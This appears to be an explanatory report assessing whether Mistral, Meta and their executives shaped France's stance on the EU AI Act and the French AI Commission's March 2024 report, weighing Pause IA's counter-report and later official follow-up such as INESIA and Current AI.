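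*Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the talks between the two companies had taken "some months of work". That timing makes the overlap with Mistral's lobbying credible and means officials were dealing with a company whose commercial ties they did not fully know. It does not show that Microsoft directed the lobbying. Mistral had its own reasons to want lighter rules and had been seeking them since the summer. Microsoft's investment, worth less than 1 per cent of Mistral's value at the time, would also have bought little control. No public finding that Mistral acted as a front for Microsoft has come to light.

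### O's testimony under oath

When O spoke to the parliamentary committee of inquiry on 13 May 2026, its rapporteur, Cyrielle Chatelain, suggested that he had been a minister when the AI Act talks began and was working for Mistral when they ended. He replied that his positions had not changed "one iota" and offered to send her quotations. He said the parts of the law he had criticised in public had appeared in September 2023.

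The date O gave is wrong for most of what he criticised. Parliament adopted its rules for foundation models in June 2023, and the letter he helped to start followed within weeks. Before August, AI Business quoted him as saying that Parliament's approach "de facto prohibits the emergence" of large European models. He also contradicted himself at the same hearing by tracing the rules on models to the March 2023 letter about AI risks signed by Elon Musk. He may have been thinking of the computing threshold, which negotiators introduced that autumn, but he was speaking of everything he had publicly opposed, and he had begun opposing the rules publicly before then.

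O's claim that he has been consistent is partly right. At a technology conference in New York in 2022, while still a minister, he said, "As far as I'm concerned, we need more regulation", and accepted that Europe might end up with different AI rules from America's. This fits his later views if he always wanted to regulate uses of AI rather than the models themselves. He told the Assemblée nationale that the original AI Act was well balanced. He even wanted stricter rules for AI aimed at children, although his present company sells such products.

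France's conduct in 2022 makes that defence harder. France chaired the Council in the first half of the year, and in May, the month O left office, its negotiators proposed duties for makers of general-purpose AI systems that customers might put to high-risk uses. Those duties differed from the rules O later fought because they depended on possible uses, not computing power. But they still fell on developers who might not know what their customers would do, which is what he and Mistral found unreasonable about the 2023 rules.

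### Would France have taken this line anyway?

French policy changed between May 2022 and the summer of 2023. In that period, OpenAI released ChatGPT and three French researchers left American companies to found Mistral. The government had been promoting a national AI industry since 2018, and rules on foundation models now had a clear downside for that industry. Barrot made this point to the Senate, arguing that France had missed one technological shift and had to be ahead on the next.

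This explanation requires no secret influence, but it still leaves Mistral a role. The company gave ministers something to protect and told them which rules would hurt it. Macron could have backed it out of conviction. The French state also has money at stake through an indirect share in Mistral, and as recently as November 2026 Mensch was denying that the company was Macron's "personal project", according to eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project': CEO* (2026). Mistral most likely strengthened the government's existing preference and supplied technical arguments for it. How much weaker France's position would have been without the lobbying is guesswork.

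Mensch plays down what small companies can achieve in Brussels. He told MPs that American firms have far more lobbyists there and "win the game" whenever new rules appear. The argument serves his interests, since he has been accused of having a decisive influence, but it does draw attention to the larger companies, which wanted much the same thing.

### Meta and LeCun

The case that Meta shaped France's position is much weaker. Meta had an interest in any exemption for open models, and the adopted text exempts many of them from the documentation duties. It also has the means to lobby. Meta, Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million on influencing EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*. But that figure combines the five companies' spending across all technology laws, and it dates from after the AI Act was negotiated.

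Nothing comparable to Mistral's dinner at the Élysée connects Yann LeCun to France's position. Corporate Europe Observatory mentions Meta only as a company with a member on the AI Commission. The chief executives it describes visiting European leaders are those of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft. Morin-Desailly named neither Meta nor LeCun in the Senate. LeCun may have argued inside the AI Commission against regulating models, but no public record shows it. The charge against him on the AI Act rests on his employer's interest and his seat on the commission.

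### What became of the rules

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. Shortly before, the European Commission published a voluntary code of practice that companies can follow to show that they comply, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. In 2023, the three governments had wanted a code in place of binding rules. Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic signed the Commission's code, according to Bertuzzi (2025) in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models*. Aleph Alpha said it would accept only the first two chapters, since it had stopped developing the most advanced models. Meta publicly refused to sign.

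Compliance has been tiresome but affordable for Mistral. Mensch told the committee of inquiry that five people worked on compliance with data protection, copyright and AI Act rules. He argued that the same burden would deter new founders and that technology regulation favours large companies. This is a stronger argument against the rules than Mistral's own experience, though the threshold exempts most new firms from the strictest ones.

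The 2026 changes to the AI Act postponed a different part of the law, the duties for high-risk uses of AI such as recruitment, which were due to apply that August. The European Commission had proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027 for most such uses, and August 2028 for AI built into products like medical devices. O told MPs that he regretted the delay, especially where children were concerned. He and Mistral had argued for regulating uses of AI rather than the models themselves, but the rules on models took effect first.

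## Whether industry members shaped the March 2024 report

Mensch, O, LeCun and Barral could influence the AI Commission's report more directly than the AI Act, because they were four of the fifteen people who approved the report. The discussions behind it are not public, so critics have looked for industry's influence in what the AI Commission recommended and what it left out.

### What the AI Commission recommended

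The AI Commission made 25 recommendations and asked the state to spend €5 billion a year on AI for five years. France had previously committed about €3 billion over eight years, Aghion told Parliament's science and technology office, according to OPECST's *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot* (2024). Annual spending would therefore have risen about thirteenfold. The summary sets out six lines of action:

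- train the population and hold public debates, including in "AI cafés";
- create a €10 billion "France & AI" fund, with €7 billion from companies and €3 billion from the state;
- bring more computing power to France through joint purchasing, public guarantees and a tax credit;
- make personal, health and cultural data easier to use;
- free public researchers from administrative constraints, pay them more and double their resources;
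- set up a World AI Organization, an international fund for public-interest AI and a scheme to share computing power with developing countries.

The AI Commission also backed open models, concluding that they pose no significant additional risk compared with closed ones. On biological weapons, it relied on a single study by the research organisation RAND. It conceded that open models cut the cost of producing disinformation by 70 per cent and make non-consensual images easier to create, but argued that restricting new models would not help because existing ones could already be used for both. That argument does not cover new abilities that a more capable model might have.

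The French Artificial Intelligence Commission was less hostile to the AI Act than the government had been during the negotiations. In its summary, the commission relies on the Act to demand transparency about training data, to be implemented "in the simplest possible way", and does not ask for the law to be repealed or delayed. Bouverot likewise told MPs and senators that the law had been adopted and the task was now to apply it sensibly.

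A footnote on American reporting rules comes closer to Mistral's position. In it, the AI Commission called thresholds based on computing operations "a poor measure" of what a model can do. It argued that a developer could stay below a threshold by splitting up the training, or cross one merely by refining an existing model. Both objections apply equally to the AI Act's systemic-risk threshold, which the footnote does not mention.

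The chapter on fear opens with the question of whether people should be afraid of AI. Its answer is "No, but as with any tool, we must be vigilant."

### Pause IA's counter-report

Pause IA, which had already criticised the AI Commission's membership, also wrote a counter-report, published after the chairs' hearing of 26 March 2024. The group's volunteers spent about 400 hours on it, and 14 experts reviewed it. Pause IA had no access to the Commission's deliberations, so it could identify errors and omissions but not the members responsible for them. The group was unlikely to be sympathetic to the Commission's report, but anyone can check its charges against the published text.

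The simplest charge, that the AI Commission confused two open letters, is correct. The Commission describes a declaration that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear conflict. This was a one-sentence statement published in May 2023 by the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. But the footnote cites the Future of Life Institute's March 2023 letter, which called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models.

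The mistake matters because the two texts had different aims and supporters. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed the extinction statement, so it was not simply a protest by outsiders. A panel with senior scientists from Google and Meta should have caught the error. But it looks like carelessness, since confusing the two texts didn't benefit any member's company.

Pause IA also accused the AI Commission of dismissing warnings about extinction. The report's summary refers to "horror scenarios put forward by some", and the chapter on fear compares worries about AI with the old belief that fast trains would blind their passengers. The chapter cites, as a sign of public anxiety, a poll in which 68 per cent of French respondents favoured a pause in AI development, but it does not address the arguments for a pause.

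"Dismissal" is still slightly too strong a word for the AI Commission's treatment of existential threats. The commission called them hypothetical and said they should not dominate policy, but it also asked France to build the capacity to evaluate the most advanced systems, and its diagram of risks includes "critical emergent behaviour". The commission's greater weakness was that it answered a warning about future systems mainly by describing present ones. In a later chapter it predicted that machines would overtake people in more and more areas, but the bad future it sketched involved weakened democracy, displaced workers and concentrated power, not people losing control of the machines.

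Critics are partly right that the AI Commission used evidence on jobs selectively. It compared 321 French firms that adopted AI between 2018 and 2020 with 897 that did not, and found that employment grew faster among the adopters. It admitted that the adopters might have taken business, and therefore jobs, from competitors. It also reported the unfavourable findings that firms using AI for marketing or administration cut some office jobs and that work for American freelancers declined after ChatGPT appeared.

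The chapter's opening presents the evidence selectively. It says that AI could directly replace just 5 per cent of jobs in a country like France, in line with a study by the International Labour Organization. A few pages later, the chapter cites an International Monetary Fund study in which 60 per cent of jobs are highly exposed to AI and about half of those, or roughly 30 per cent of all jobs, could be automated. The opening does not mention this much higher estimate. The chapter also treats a fall in resignations at one company as a sign that generative AI is good for employment, although fewer resignations do not mean more hiring.

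The remaining criticism, that the report is silent on AI safety research, is the most damaging because it concerns where the money would go. The summary proposes doubling public AI research without reserving any of it for safety. It does propose evaluating AI systems, but evaluation measures whether a model behaves dangerously, while safety research also looks for ways to prevent this. The panel had no specialist in AI safety, which is enough to explain the omission without lobbying, though the omission also spared the companies an awkward subject.

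### Who would gain

The table compares six of the report's recommendations with the interests of Mistral and Meta. Three of the six would have imposed costs on at least one of the companies. This is a fairer test than looking only for passages that suit them.

| Recommendation | Mistral | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| "France & AI" fund | Possible gain | No clear gain |
| More computing power in France | Clear gain | Possible gain |
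| Support for open models | Gain | Gain |
| Transparency about training data | Cost | Cost |
| Tougher competition policy | Probable gain | Cost |
| 1 per cent of computing power for developing countries | Small cost | Larger cost |

The fund favours Mistral less obviously than its size suggests. The AI Commission intended it for start-ups that apply AI and for smaller businesses modernising their operations, whereas Mistral makes the underlying models. But in the same chapter, the Commission complains that European funds rarely invest more than €30 million when some companies need hundreds of millions or billions, and Mistral fits that description well.

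Computing power is the strongest match. The AI Commission wanted France to secure at least 30,000 advanced AI chips in 2024, and its estimates of demand by 2026 add up to that number:

- 5 companies training foundation models × 2,000 chips = 10,000
- 50 companies refining models × 200 chips = 10,000
- 1,000 companies using models × 10 chips = 10,000

Five companies like Mistral would thus account for a third of the total. Only two French companies appeared in the ranking of leading foundation models that the AI Commission cited, so Mistral would have been among the main beneficiaries. Meta could have gained differently, because the AI Commission suggested that France might negotiate to host a technology giant's computing centre.

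Other proposals went against Meta's interests. The AI Commission blamed lax competition policy for letting the American giants, including Meta and Google, take control of whole sectors and discourage new firms. It wanted European competition law extended to the AI supply chain. The AI Commission expected Meta to own 600,000 chips. Under the 1 per cent scheme, a company with that many would have had to offer the equivalent of 6,000, a fifth of the number the AI Commission wanted for France's private sector. LeCun and Barral plainly either did not control the text or did not use that control to protect their employers.

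Both companies would also have faced demands over copyright. Bouverot told Parliament that the AI Commission wanted a platform through which authors and other rights holders could negotiate payment with AI companies, collectively if necessary. That proposal fits the expertise of Bensamoun, the copyright lawyer on the panel, much better than the interests of Mensch or LeCun.

### Why a match does not identify the author

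A recommendation that suits Mistral may be in the report because Mensch argued for it, but the government had also asked the panel to help put France "at the forefront of the AI revolution". Any panel with those instructions would probably have asked for chips and investment. Comparing the recommendations with members' business interests can therefore show that a proposal served a member's company, but not that the member put it in the report.

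The academics also had interests at stake. Doubling public research and raising researchers' pay would benefit the universities and institutes where five members worked. At the hearing, Bouverot called for more places to study the risks of AI and cited a new institute co-founded by the ENS, whose board she chaired. These interests don't make the proposals wrong, but a critic who treats every match between a proposal and a member's interests as proof of influence would have to accuse the academics as well.

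Mensch and LeCun may have pressed for support for open models, but the idea also had backers with no stake in Mistral or Meta. Varoquaux had helped create scikit-learn, a free software library widely used in machine learning. Aghion defended open source before Parliament, arguing that it lets outsiders evaluate models and makes it easier for new companies to compete.

The optimism about jobs is easier to trace to Aghion than to industry. He presented the employment findings to Parliament. The chapter also cites an earlier study he co-wrote with Simon Bunel, one of the AI Commission's rapporteurs. That study found that French firms adopting industrial machinery went on to employ more people than their competitors.

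The approval process also hides individual influence. Members gave their "general approval" to a text that represented "a majority consensus", so a member could have opposed a recommendation without any record of it. The industry members were one short of a majority, but they may not have needed a majority to keep a subject off the agenda, and nobody on the panel was an obvious person to insist on including safety research.

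### What LeCun and Mensch said elsewhere

Critics also point to individual members' public statements. LeCun, whose views were well known, told the BBC in June 2023 that fears of AI threatening humanity were "preposterously ridiculous", though he accepted that machines would one day surpass human intelligence. The AI Commission later took a milder version of this position, predicting that machines would overtake people gradually and giving little space to the danger. This resemblance is the best evidence that LeCun influenced the text, but many French scientists and officials shared his scepticism, and others also predicted gradual progress.

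In November 2023, two months into the AI Commission's work, LeCun and Mensch signed a letter to President Biden about his executive order on AI. The letter claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, the difficulty of explaining why a model gives a particular answer. This was false, because researchers could explain only some of what happens inside a model and had no general method for explaining large ones. The claim also served both men's companies, because rules on open models are harder to justify if anyone can see how the models work.

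That claim does not appear in the AI Commission's report. The commission wrote that outsiders need more than a model's code to inspect it properly; they also need tools and knowledge of the training methods and data. This is more cautious than the letter, though it does not settle how far anyone can explain a large model. The signatures are therefore good evidence that Mensch and LeCun were willing to endorse the claim, but weaker evidence that they imposed it on their colleagues.

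Mensch testified to the French Senate after the AI Commission had finished its work. Pause IA dates the hearing to 14 June 2024, but the Senate's own notice, *Mercredi 22 mai, la commission des affaires économiques entend M. Arthur Mensch*, gives 22 May and is the better authority. Mensch played down the danger of losing control by arguing that people who write this kind of software always control what it does. The AI Commission was more cautious in the report he had approved two months earlier, warning that AI systems can be wrong because they work with probabilities and that some of these failures would persist.

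### Other critics and later official reports

Like Pause IA, the UGICT-CGT and the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA criticised the report. The UGICT-CGT represents engineers, managers and technicians in the CGT union confederation, and the Centre is a French AI safety group. Neither had a seat on the commission. The commission's only trade unionist, Salis-Madinier, came from a rival confederation, the CFDT.

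The chairs had defended their work before the counter-report appeared. Bouverot told Parliament that they had examined the risks with "reasoned optimism" and wanted to avoid repeating the experience of social media, whose dangers France had recognised too late. She regretted that they had not dealt better with AI's environmental impact. Aghion said they expected neither mass unemployment nor automatic growth. These remarks answer the accusation of blind enthusiasm but not the complaint about safety research.

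Later official work suggests that the AI Commission's tone was not peculiar to people from industry. That November, Parliament's science office (OPECST) published Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin's *Les nouveaux développements de l'intelligence artificielle* (2024), a study written by one MP and two senators. In the summary, OPECST complains of both irrational anxieties and excessive expectations, much as the AI Commission had warned against both pessimism and optimism.

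CESE (2025), the assembly that represents employers, unions and associations to the French government, was more demanding about oversight than the AI Commission. It wanted the European Commission's AI Office to carry out regular, independent and public audits of AI models, and developers to document where their data came from and what biases it might contain. The AI Commission had also wanted audits and transparency, but it hoped binding standards would come mainly from a world organisation that, unlike the AI Office, did not exist.

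### What France did with the recommendations

The government adopted parts of the programme, often in a different form. The Conseil national du numérique, which panel member Babinet co-chaired, developed the network of AI cafés. In May 2024 the state chose nine university clusters for AI training and research, although the call for candidates was already open while the AI Commission was writing its report. In February 2025 the state investment bank Bpifrance, a shareholder in Mistral, announced that it would put up to €10 billion into AI by 2029. The AI Commission had proposed a "France & AI" fund of the same size, but wanted most of the money to come from large companies.

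Bouverot organised the international AI summit in Paris in February 2025 as Macron's special envoy. She had told Parliament in March 2024 that hosting it would be an opportunity to promote global governance. The summit brought pledges of €109 billion in private investment in France, mainly for data centres, but it did not create a World AI Organization. The United States and Britain declined to sign the final declaration.

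The proposed public-interest fund fared better. At the summit, governments, foundations and companies launched Current AI with an initial $400 million and a target of $2.5 billion over five years, close to the €500 million a year that the AI Commission had proposed. Martin Tisné, the commission's civil-society member, led it. The clearest connection between a member's field of work, a recommendation and a new institution therefore involves someone from outside industry.

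Pause IA got little of what it wanted from the summit, which emphasized building faster. But a few days earlier, the government had announced a national institute for the evaluation and security of AI (INESIA). It coordinates existing public bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI and the computer science institute Inria, and has no separate legal status. The institute gave France some of the evaluation capacity that the AI Commission had requested, and put public researchers to work on a subject that Pause IA had accused the commission of neglecting.
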